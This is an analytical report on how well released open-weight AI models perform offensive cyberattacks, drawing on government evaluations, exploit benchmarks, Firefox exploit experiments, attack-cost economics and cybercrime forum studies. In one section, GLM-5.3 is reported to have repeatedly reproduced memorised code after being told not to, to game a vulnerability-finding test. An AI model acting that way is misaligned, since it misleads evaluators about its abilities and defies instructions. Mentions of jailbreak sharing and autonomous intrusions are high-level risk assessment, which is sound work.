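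GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per task, the closest matches were the same closed models.

AISI also ran the models on its cyber ranges, mainly one called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model started with access to the network and had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not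 been among the leading closed models for cyber work.

Taking the tasks and ranges together, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind closed models. In its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The gap narrowed even though closed models were improving quickly up to February 2026.

AISI treats the range comparison as the weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks, so one awkward step that holds a model back can distort the result. The record of where a model stalled also doesn't show why it stalled. The model may have lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long plan.

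The ranges are also unrealistic because they have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. This probably has little effect on the measured gap, since every model attacked the same undefended network. It matters much more for judging whether a model could break into a real company, where a clumsy failure partway through might alert the security team and end the attack.

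CAISI used different tests and reached a similar estimate, that GLM-5.2's cyber ability matches Opus 4.6's. In these tests, it ran the newer closed models, including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, with their system-level safeguards switched off. Such comparisons show when an ability becomes available without the developer's controls, but they can understate what an open-weight release adds for a criminal, who would otherwise have to use the closed model with its safeguards on.

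### Kimi K3 completes the range once in ten runs

Within weeks, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed the attack that GLM-5.2 had failed to finish. UK AISI and CAISI ran Kimi K3 ten times on The Last Ones, and it completed all 32 steps in one run. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. Four publicly released closed models had already completed all the steps, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

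One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10% and each run is independent, someone who paid for 20 runs would have an 88% chance of at least one complete attack. A failed run on the test range only costs money, but in a monitored network it may alert the defenders, so repetition would help most against victims who don't monitor their networks.

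Kimi K3 also beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, collecting 32% of the flags to GLM-5.2's 24%. But it never reached arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Someone able to finish the exploit might still find Kimi K3's partial work useful, but the benchmark doesn't test people and models working together.

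The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were both strongest on short, well-defined problems. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved three problems that required several stages of exploitation and a change of approach when the first failed. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack chain.

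### What a run costs

A model's abilities matter more if many attackers can afford to use it, and AISI's study includes some of the few published prices. A run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open-weight models through other providers. An attacker using rented or private hardware would also pay a different amount.

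One run with Opus 4.5 costs as much as about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but the extra runs add little if they all stall at the same point, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weaker of the two open-weight models on the range. A fairer comparison uses only tasks that both models in a pair solve every time. On those, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These are likely to be the easier tasks, so the savings may not extend to the hardest work. For routine work, though, an open-weight model can be more than 40 times cheaper than a closed model of similar ability.

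### GLM-5.3 on exploit benchmarks

GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published on 28 August, was a much bigger advance than Kimi K3. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to Z.ai. The table compares that score with the other published ones.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Where the figure comes from |
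|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, another test | Open | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai, in eWeek |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% | Z.ai's comparison, in eWeek |

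Results can shift by a few points between tests, as GLM-5.2's two scores did, so the small difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is little evidence that either model is more capable. Shifts of that size are too small to explain Mythos 5's lead.

The top models now score almost the same on CyberGym, with GLM-5.3 at 84.5%, Mythos 5 at 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. The gap is wider on ExploitGym, a test of building attacks, where GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247 in the same time. Taken at face value, these results mean that GLM-5.3 had caught up with the leading closed models at finding known flaws, but not at turning flaws into attacks.

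Z.ai and Anthropic both have commercial reasons to present GLM-5.3 as powerful, but their measurements agree with each other and with those of governments. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference of six in 410 is well within what chance could produce. (These are shares of attempts, 12% and 14%, so they aren't comparable with the shares of flags in the table.)

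CAISI judged GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its own assessment, published on 17 September and quoted by Fasano and colleagues. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an assessment on 30 October and found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai had claimed the same improvement when it released the model.

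AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 roughly repeated Mythos Preview's jump in building exploits just under five months later, within AISI's range of four to seven months. Closed models had improved again by then, as Mythos 5's score shows.

### Irregular's scenarios and the memorised code

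Evidence on whether GLM-5.3 can carry out whole attacks is thinner and less striking. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular tested the official release on 13 scenarios that drew on real incidents. The model had to choose its own route through a simulated network, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from failures. It refused no scenarios and completed three at least once each. In those three, it moved from an initial foothold to internal services, worked across several machines and extracted the target data.

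GLM-5.3's result was Irregular's best for any open-weight model. The model still trails the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, about eight months before the GLM-5.3 weights came out. If that is the right comparison, the gap is wider for long attacks than for building single exploits. AISI found the same pattern with GLM-5.2.

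Irregular found the cheating in separate tests, in which it added flaws to open-source programs and asked the model to find them. The researchers reviewed a sample of successful runs with the help of an AI agent and found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of them. This code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes supported a conclusion it had already reached.

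A model that has memorized the original program can compare it with the altered one and find what the testers changed. No instruction forbade this, but it undermines the test. The shortcut wouldn't usually expose an undiscovered flaw, because the memorized copy would contain it too, so a high score on planted flaws can overstate how well a model finds new ones. Cutting off internet access doesn't help, since the code is already in the model's weights. Irregular had seen closed models do the same thing, so the problem probably inflates scores for both released and closed models.

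Irregular then told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. The researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting the result testers are looking for by breaking a rule that made the result meaningful. For an attacker, a model that ignores limits may find routes that a more obedient one would miss, but it is also harder to direct and may do something that exposes the operation.

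The memorised code doesn't invalidate the three completed scenarios, which came from a different test. It also doesn't affect benchmarks such as ExploitBench in the same way, because they give the model the patch. Memorisation could still help a model if its training data included published write-ups of the flaws.

### Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an October experiment in which the research group Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes security fixes in its open-source code before the updated browser reaches users, a delay known as the patch gap. Epoch AI gave the model only what was public when each version came out and asked it to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer. It allowed up to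 48 hours per attempt and ran the tests offline, so no real user was at risk.

GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A visitor would only have had to open a web page for the attack to work. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Once started, the model worked without human help, diagnosing its own crashes and dropping approaches that failed. Epoch AI described the task as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, intervened.

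The $1,000 excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, or almost $17,000 for each of six versions, including building a realistic offline copy and running preliminary tests. On RAND's scale, $1,000 is within the budget of an amateur's OC1 operation, while $100,000 is well into OC3, the level of established criminal groups. An amateur could keep the cost to $1,000 only if someone else shared or sold the preparation. A group that had already paid for it could reuse it on each new version at little extra cost.

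The six attacks were also not independent, so their success is weaker evidence than six independent successes would be. All the attacks on the most recent versions relied on a second, unpublished flaw as well as the one the patch revealed. Epoch AI reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version of 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder, and how much harder will depend on whether a model can find a replacement flaw. Because these attacks needed a second flaw, the experiment also tested more than the ability to read a patch.

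Mythos Preview's lower success rate in Anthropic's earlier N-day study, where it built working exploits for eight of 18 Firefox patches, is no basis for ranking GLM-5.3 above it, because the two studies measured success differently. Anthropic counted patches, while Epoch AI counted browser versions, and an attacker needs only one usable patch to compromise a version. If a model succeeded with eight patches in 18 and a version contained three independent ones, it would have about an 83% chance of exploiting at least one. Anthropic also required the exploit to run code of the attacker's choosing, while Epoch AI required it to read and send a file.

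Both studies suggest, however, that exploiting a fresh patch is getting easier. It used to take an expert or special access to a frontier model, and it now takes a downloadable model, some preparation and a day or two. Firefox and Chrome each release updates weekly, which leaves enough time to build an exploit that takes 12 to 48 hours. In Anthropic's study, Mythos Preview produced eight complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, without source code to read. Epoch AI has not tested whether open-weight models can do this, though it expects the threat to grow.

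### Conflicting results on Chrome

Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 on computing for similar attacks against Chrome, but none worked. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported a successful attack on Chrome with a smaller model. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 Flash, a lighter version of GLM-5.3, built a reliable attack for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

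The most likely explanation is that the two tasks had different starting points. Epoch AI wanted an attack on the current browser and gave GLM-5.3 only what was public at the time, so the model had to work out which fixes were worth exploiting and get past all of Chrome's up-to-date defences. ExploitBench, which Anthropic also used, supplies a flaw, its patch and an old version of V8. If the Chrome demonstration began with similar material, the model had much less to do. The demonstration probably still involved more than a benchmark task, since *Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия* (Antipov, 2026) describes a complex chain of exploits.

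The costs are also hard to compare because $20.40 is the price of one attack, while Epoch AI's $100,000 covers everything it tried. Leaving out failed runs makes an experiment look cheaper than it was.

Neither result settles how safe Chrome is. Ament and colleagues say their failure isn't strong evidence that such attacks would fail with better prompts or a more capable open-weight model. Anthropic's figure shows that exploitation itself can be very cheap under favourable conditions, which criminals may not have. Testing the same model on the same current version of Chrome with both groups' methods would show how much of the difference comes from the starting material.

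### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The best-known study of this question, from a year before these results, was reassuring. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, using a method that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. For cybersecurity, they trained gpt-oss further on capture-the-flag problems, in a setting where it could write and run code.

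Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that was below the "High" level of cyber ability in OpenAI's safety policy. The researchers found that gpt-oss did not substantially advance what open-weight models could do. OpenAI, which was judging its own product, says the results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

The finding may well have been right about gpt-oss, but it is not evidence about the far stronger models that followed. The released version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 compromised six versions of Firefox without any malicious fine-tuning. The capture-the-flag problems that OpenAI trained on are also a limited guide to the later danger because they are narrow, whereas the 2026 results include complete exploits and attacks across whole networks.

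OpenAI's method remains more useful than its result. AISI, CAISI and Irregular tested open-weight models largely as released. AISI made no special effort to improve the models' performance and says it probably underestimated them slightly. An attacker with enough money and skill can do what OpenAI did and train a model further on the specific kind of attack they plan. Nobody has published a test showing how much more GLM-5.3 could do after such training.

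### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The evidence on Kimi K3.1 Pro is mixed, and most of it comes from its developer, Moonshot. The model scored lower than a DeepSeek model on Moonshot's own exploit test. But Ament and colleagues wrote shortly before the weights came out that, based on early benchmark scores, it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at turning new patches into exploits.

Moonshot's filtering of the training data doesn't rule this out. A model that has seen fewer examples of attacks may still be very good at reading code and fixing its own mistakes, which made up much of the work in the Firefox experiment. As of early December, no government institute appears to have published an assessment of K3.1 Pro. Testing it with the Firefox experiment or The Last Ones would show whether the filtering made a practical difference.

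## How release could change the number of attacks

Releasing a model that can build exploits can increase the number of attacks by drawing in new attackers or by letting existing ones try more often. The size of the increase depends on what limited them before. A model can make up for missing skill or time, but it does little for a criminal who has no way to launder money.

### The volume uplift formula

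Murray and colleagues calculate volume uplift by comparing that product with and without a model:

Volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with the model) ÷ (attackers × attempts per attacker, in the baseline)

All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Situation | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Safeguarded AI | 1,200 | 6 | 7,200 |
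| Unsafeguarded AI | 1,500 | 7 | 10,500 |

Unsafeguarded AI raises the number of attempted attacks to 2.1 times the level with no AI, but only about 1.46 times the level with safeguarded AI. The second figure isolates the effect of the missing safeguards, and reflects 25% more attackers, each making about 17% more attempts. This split matters for choosing countermeasures because vetted access mainly reduces the number of attackers, while bans mainly limit how often each one can try.

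The total number of attempts can rise even if the average per attacker falls. If the 300 newcomers made only two attempts each and the other 1,200 attackers stayed at six, the average would fall from 6 to 5.2 while the total rose from 7,200 to 7,800.

Murray and colleagues' own estimates correspond to the 2.1, since they compare full access to a model's dangerous abilities with no AI.

### When an attack is worth attempting

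Most criminals attack for money, so the number of attempts depends partly on how many would be profitable. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) gives the expected payoff of an attack as pV − C, where p is the chance of success, V is the attacker's gain if it succeeds, and C is the cost of the attempt. A purely profit-seeking attacker goes ahead if the expected payoff is positive.

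If a model makes attacks cheaper, they can become more common even if each is less likely to succeed. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of earning $100,000, for an expected gain of $1,000. It costs $1,500 in skilled work and $500 in servers, stolen passwords and payments to money launderers. The attacker would lose $1,000 on average, so doesn't attempt it. If a model cuts the cost of skilled work to $100, the total cost falls to $600 and the attack makes $400 on average. It would still make $100 on average if using the model reduced the chance of success to 0.7%. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes a similar argument about criminals who seek profit from a large number of victims.

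One exploit can work on many victims. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) models the value of such an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. At $100 profit per victim, an exploit that costs $50,000 to develop needs 500 victims to break even, while one that costs $1,000 needs ten. Lower development costs can therefore make it profitable to attack software with few users.

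A shortage of skilled attackers has limited the number of attacks. Irregular calls this "attacker scarcity", and its *Offense at Scale* gives the example of a 50-person software company that faces little risk of an expert break-in because the few people capable of one have more valuable targets. If models make expert work easy to obtain, companies like this can no longer rely on being overlooked. A model could have this effect just by speeding up the steps that used to require a specialist, without carrying out the whole attack.

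*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes tracking attack costs the way economists track inflation, using a "basket of cyber goods" of typical attacks. Researchers would measure how much AI changes the cost of each stage of an attack. Measuring this separately for hosted and open-weight models would show how much of any fall in cost comes from release, which most existing cost studies don't show.

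### Less skill, lower costs and more attacks at once

The clearest evidence that attackers now need less skill comes from two rounds of tests at RAND. In the first, novices and more technical users almost never solved the harder hacking challenges, even with eight hours and help from leading chatbots from August 2025. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands themselves. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when processes stalled.

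*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) analysed 97,895 AI-related threads on cybercrime forums from November 2022 to December 2025, then added a sample running to 10 July 2026. It found that AI coding tools mostly saved time for people who could already program. Beginners gained little from the tools, and had less need of them because ready-made attack scripts were already circulating. Complaints from newcomers in 2026 suggested that producing anything useful still took considerable expertise.

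The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. RAND gave the model a clear goal and a practice system with a known flaw, while forum members were trying to make money, which also requires a victim, a working business and a way to get paid. RAND's result shows that a novice can now carry out a technical step that was recently out of reach, but the forum study suggests that difficulty with this step was often not what kept novices from succeeding.

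In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz measured costs more directly. They built ten websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real incident, and tested three hosted models from 2025. The models solved nine of the ten challenges. Six cost less than $1 per success and the other three between $1 and $10, including the cost of failed runs. When the researchers gave the models a whole domain to search instead of one target, the models solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

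These prices exclude the cost of building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying someone to supervise it. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap that changes everything for business* (2026) compares the models' total cost of under $50 with almost $100,000 for human researchers. The higher figure probably comes from the rewards listed for the original flaws, which add up to $92,300, including $12,000 for the challenge the models failed. Rewards reflect what a flaw is worth to the company that pays them, so they are a poor measure of what it costs a person to find one. The saving is probably large, but far less than the 2,000-fold the comparison implies.

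A person working alone can usually attack only one or two victims at once, but someone using models can attack several. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters who used AI agents for nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

RAND, Wiz and Irregular, and the ShinyHunters operator all used hosted models, so their results show what AI adds to attacks but provide little evidence of what release adds. Open-weight models make similar help available without a provider, and AISI found them only months behind closed models on cyber tasks. They can also be cheaper to run, but price alone may not matter much. In the invented $600 attack, the model costs at most $100, so even a free model would cut the total by no more than a sixth. Releasing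 weights could make more difference by letting attackers do more work in parallel. Hughes and colleagues found forum members running into usage limits on hosted services and looking for cheap premium accounts, whereas someone who runs a model privately is limited only by hardware.

### No account to lose and no provider watching

Someone who misuses a hosted model risks losing the account. The direct cost may be small. For example, if an attacker has a 10% chance of losing the account on each attempt, and a new account costs $100, the risk adds an average of $10 to the cost of an attempt. The interruption can be a bigger setback, because the attacker may have to find a new way past the safeguards or rebuild the tools that depended on the account.

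Hughes and colleagues found that this friction had an effect. From late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks had become hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many began sharing jailbreaks for offline models, which a provider's updates can't disable. The researchers concluded that safeguards made it harder for beginners to use AI at scale, even though determined people could get round them. This is some of the best evidence that missing safeguards could increase the number of attacks, because it comes from the people the safeguards were meant to stop.

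Attackers who run a model privately avoid these interruptions because no provider can see what they are doing. The victim can still detect the attack on its own network, and loses only the chance of a warning from a provider. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* quotes Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin as saying that an attacker can run GLM-5.2 locally "with zero visibility to any provider or defender", which overstates the problem for defenders.

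The lack of monitoring may also encourage people who have never tried an attack. A hosted service keeps records that police may later obtain, which probably deters some people. Those people don't appear in lists of banned accounts, so a release could increase the number of attackers without any visible change in misuse of hosted models.

### What a model does not supply

Resilience's *Agentic attacks can now be done at the price of a laptop* predicts a step change in attack frequency over the next several quarters, now that a capable model can run with no cloud account or rate limit. Resilience has a commercial interest in cyber insurance, so it may benefit if companies expect more attacks. The prediction also depends on whether lack of access to a capable model was the main obstacle to attacks, and research on cybercrime suggests that for many criminals it was not.

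Much of cybercrime was automated before language models. Hughes and colleagues describe an economy in which criminals rent tools and buy access to networks that others have broken into. These businesses often stay small because of routine work such as running servers, dealing with customers and cashing out (turning stolen data or ransom payments into spendable money). A model can help with some of this, but it can't supply a trusted money launderer. In 2026, forum members often announced that they had finished an AI-assisted project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

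The JadePuffer ransomware attack shows how an operation can go wrong at this stage. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), one hacker used AI agents for most of the work, from writing exploit code to negotiating with the victim. But the AI may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, and the data was encrypted in a way that did not allow recovery. An attacker whose victims cannot pay or recover their files will not earn much. Such an attack still adds to the number of attacks and can do serious damage, but a criminal seeking profit would have little reason to continue after repeatedly failing to get paid.

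Competition can also reduce the rewards. If many groups use the same model against the same victims, each may earn less, which lowers V in the payoff formula and may partly limit the growth in attackers. Hughes and colleagues saw this kind of saturation in romance fraud and low-quality advertising websites. They found no comparable evidence for ransomware, so it is unclear how soon saturation would occur there.

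The risk of arrest limits how many people attack and how often each one tries. Running a model privately removes one source of evidence, but payments, rented servers and conversations with accomplices still leave traces. In the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of change. The reasons given included the risk of detection by police and a lack of infrastructure. This reasoning is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because most of the estimates came from an AI model playing the part of security experts.

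Attackers also have to choose targets. People still did this in the operations that Anthropic examined, and tests by Wiz Research and Irregular suggest that this is because AI agents are poor at deciding where to look. In one real investigation, an agent spent about an hour and made some 500 tool calls searching for the cause of a break-in, but found nothing. A person who started again with a wider search found it in about five minutes. As agents improve at this, the need for people to choose targets will limit attacks less.

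If releasing these models leads to more attacks, small organisations may face the largest increase. Surnow argues in *Who Pays* that large companies offer bigger ransoms but can also afford better security, while small and foreign firms are less likely to get access to the strongest defensive models. Attackers may find it worthwhile to target small firms that never justified an expert's time if a model can do the work for a few dollars.

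Computing power is the limit most specific to open-weight models. Each additional copy running at the same time needs more of it, which limits how many attacks can run in parallel. If an attacker rents hardware, the cloud company can close the account, though it usually sees less of what the customer is doing than a model provider would. Smaller models need less computing power but are generally less capable.

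These limits affect some attackers less than others. A state intelligence service doesn't need to turn an attack into money and has little fear of arrest at home, and a hacktivist, who attacks for a political cause, may not want money. Skilled labour may be a larger part of what limits these attackers, so a model could increase their attempts more than a criminal gang's. A free, unmonitored model might make the most difference to hacktivists, because states already employ many skilled people.

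### Do attackers need open-weight models?

A common objection to worrying about release is that attackers already misuse hosted models. If they switch to an open-weight model and otherwise carry on as before, the number of attacks stays the same. In the invented example, an attacker who made six attempts with safeguarded AI and now makes six with unsafeguarded AI adds nothing to the total.

There is good evidence that misuse of hosted models is common. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, counting only cases with enough detail to study. Hughes and colleagues found that cybercrime forum members began adopting Claude widely for coding in January 2026. In July, Aaron Walton of the security company Expel told Axios that hackers were still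 more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, which took more expertise and computing power to use.

Bans don't always end the misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different points in their work, so losing one account may barely slow them down. OpenAI's 2025 report of the same title describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that came back after a ban. Attackers can also get around bans by using stolen accounts. One of the ShinyHunters operators spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an AI access key stolen during a break-in, and would have lost little if the key had stopped working.

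The objection is therefore strong for work that hosted models readily help with, such as fixing ordinary code or writing a convincing email. A criminal can often get this help without revealing what it is for. If attackers need only this kind of help, release adds little to the number of attacks.

The argument that a release only changes attackers' supplier is weaker for work that safeguards usually block. In the cases Anthropic investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Monitoring may have missed some misuse, and the Fable and Mythos models were available for only part of that period. But if the finding is broadly right, without a release such as GLM-5.3 attackers would have to use weaker models and risk being banned, so the release gives them more than a change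 of supplier.

Bans also help stop other attackers. Anthropic says it used findings from the 832 accounts to improve detection of high-risk users, and shared information from its investigations with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. An attacker who moves to a private model no longer provides this information. Even if that person makes as many attempts as before, other attackers may become harder to catch, an indirect effect that the substitution objection leaves out.

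Nobody has published good data on what attackers do after a ban. They might give up, open another account, move to a different provider or download a model, and each choice would affect attack frequency differently. The companies' reports describe accounts they caught, but don't compare them with similar attackers who weren't banned. Anthropic and OpenAI also benefit from showing that their monitoring works. The forum study is independent of them, but it covers only public forums and ends before the release of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Skilled groups that talk in private could already be using open-weight models without appearing in the study.

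Prices on criminal markets might provide some of the missing evidence. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the price of AI services that make abusive images could show how well safeguards work, since people pay more for something that is hard to get. The same could be done with prices for jailbroken chatbots and stolen AI accounts. Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon told Axios that attackers can now use GLM-5.2 to build their own versions of tools they used to buy from other criminals. If many of them do, prices for those tools should fall after a strong open-weight release. If prices fell mainly for the kinds of help that hosted models block, that would be evidence that attackers had wanted more help than those models gave them.

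## How release could change the kinds of attacks

If releasing a model leads to more attacks, the extra attacks could all be kinds that defenders already know how to stop, or they could include kinds that existing defences weren't built for. A model may affect attackers' methods, choice of victims and motives differently, so it helps to measure each separately.

### Four kinds of variety

| Kind of variety | What analysts count | How a model could increase it |
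|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Methods used at each stage of an attack, such as the entries in MITRE ATT&CK | By carrying out methods that few people have mastered |
| Flaws | The vulnerabilities that attackers exploit | By finding flaws in software that nobody has examined |
| Targets | Victims' size, industry, country and type of device | By making small or awkward victims worth the effort |
| Aims | Money, espionage, disruption, politics, curiosity | By giving skills to people with unusual motives |

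A gang that uses one exploit against hospitals, schools and law firms has varied targets but only one flaw and probably one main technique.

A simple count of attack types can mislead because it gives rare and common types equal weight. If four techniques have shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the effective number is 1 ÷ (0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 1.92. With equal shares it would be 4. If attackers then add ten more techniques but use each in only 0.1% of attacks, the count rises from 4 to 14, while the effective number rises only to about 1.96.

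The count of distinct techniques also tends to rise with the number of attacks. A technique that attackers use once in 1,000 attacks has a 63% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000, and a chance of over 99% in a sample of 5,000. A fivefold rise in attack frequency would therefore lengthen the list of observed techniques even if each technique's share of attacks stayed the same.

The effective number largely avoids this problem, but it gives almost no weight to rare types. One unusual attack on a power grid could do more harm than thousands of ordinary frauds, so analysts also need to examine rare cases individually.

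### Flaws in little-studied software

Attackers have long had to choose between sending a crude attack to millions of people and spending months on one bank, because they couldn't afford skilled work on each of a million victims. In May 2025, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models could remove this trade-off, and ran experiments to test the idea.

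Human experts concentrate on popular software because much of the work of understanding a program is the same whether it has a thousand users or a million. In one experiment, researchers looked for flaws in programs that hardly anyone studies by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported 54 possible flaws. The researchers checked every report by hand and confirmed 19, three of high severity and 16 of medium severity.

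The model cost $270 to run, or about $14 per confirmed flaw and $90 per serious one. Carlini and colleagues thought this was still too expensive for criminals because each extension had so few users. The $270 also excluded the hours people spent checking reports, and the model could not yet build working exploits for the flaws it found. Models have since become much better at building exploits. The open-weight GLM-5.3 has built them for Firefox, which is far better defended than a little-used extension, so the 2025 conclusion that this was too expensive for criminals is probably out of date.

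All 19 flaws were forms of cross-site scripting, a common mistake that lets an attacker run code in a web page that someone else is viewing. The experiment therefore found new flaws in many programs, but only one general type of weakness. If attackers use released models in the same way, defenders will face familiar mistakes in many more products. Many of those products may have nobody to fix them, since only one developer replied when the researchers reported the flaws.

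### Small organisations and neglected devices

Cheaper attacks could make small organisations more attractive targets, but more ransomware attacks on them would add little variety in victims' size because gangs already attack them often. eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that small and medium-sized businesses made up about 96% of ransomware victims whose size was known. This doesn't show that criminals prefer small businesses, since most businesses are small.

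Small firms could see a larger change in the kinds of attacks they face. Many ransomware campaigns are opportunistic and hit whoever hasn't fixed a known weakness. If expert work stops being scarce, small firms may also face prolonged, hands-on intrusions.

Poorly maintained devices could also become new targets. John Gallagher of Viakoo told SecureWorld that cheap open-weight tools would do the most damage to industrial systems, security cameras and building controls, because their owners rarely monitor or patch them. Viakoo sells security for such devices, but there is independent evidence of the neglect. The US telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of break-ins, the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, found 45,000 to 50,000 outdated wireless modems whose management pages anyone on the internet could reach. Attackers were already using devices like these to relay other attacks,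 so they don't need AI to exploit them.

A model could change what attackers do with a device after taking it over. Attackers usually use hijacked devices to flood websites with traffic, since an internet connection is the one thing the devices all have in common. Carlini and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a model could identify each device and, for instance, search a camera's pictures for valuable information.

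### Attacks tailored to each victim

Ransomware suits mass attacks because almost everyone wants their files back. But many victims have backups, and Verizon found that 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay. Criminals therefore have a reason to look for something a particular victim would pay more to protect.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model could find compromising information in half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed US energy company. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's messages and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. The model found one affair, between a man and his colleague, which it correctly inferred from clues across many emails. Reading the whole collection this way would cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee.

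A conventional tool found slightly more than 300 passwords in the Enron emails for $1.50, and just under 70% of its finds were correct. A language model found over 600 for roughly $60 to $100, and more than 95% were correct. People shared passwords by email much more often in Enron's day, so an attacker would probably find fewer in a modern inbox.

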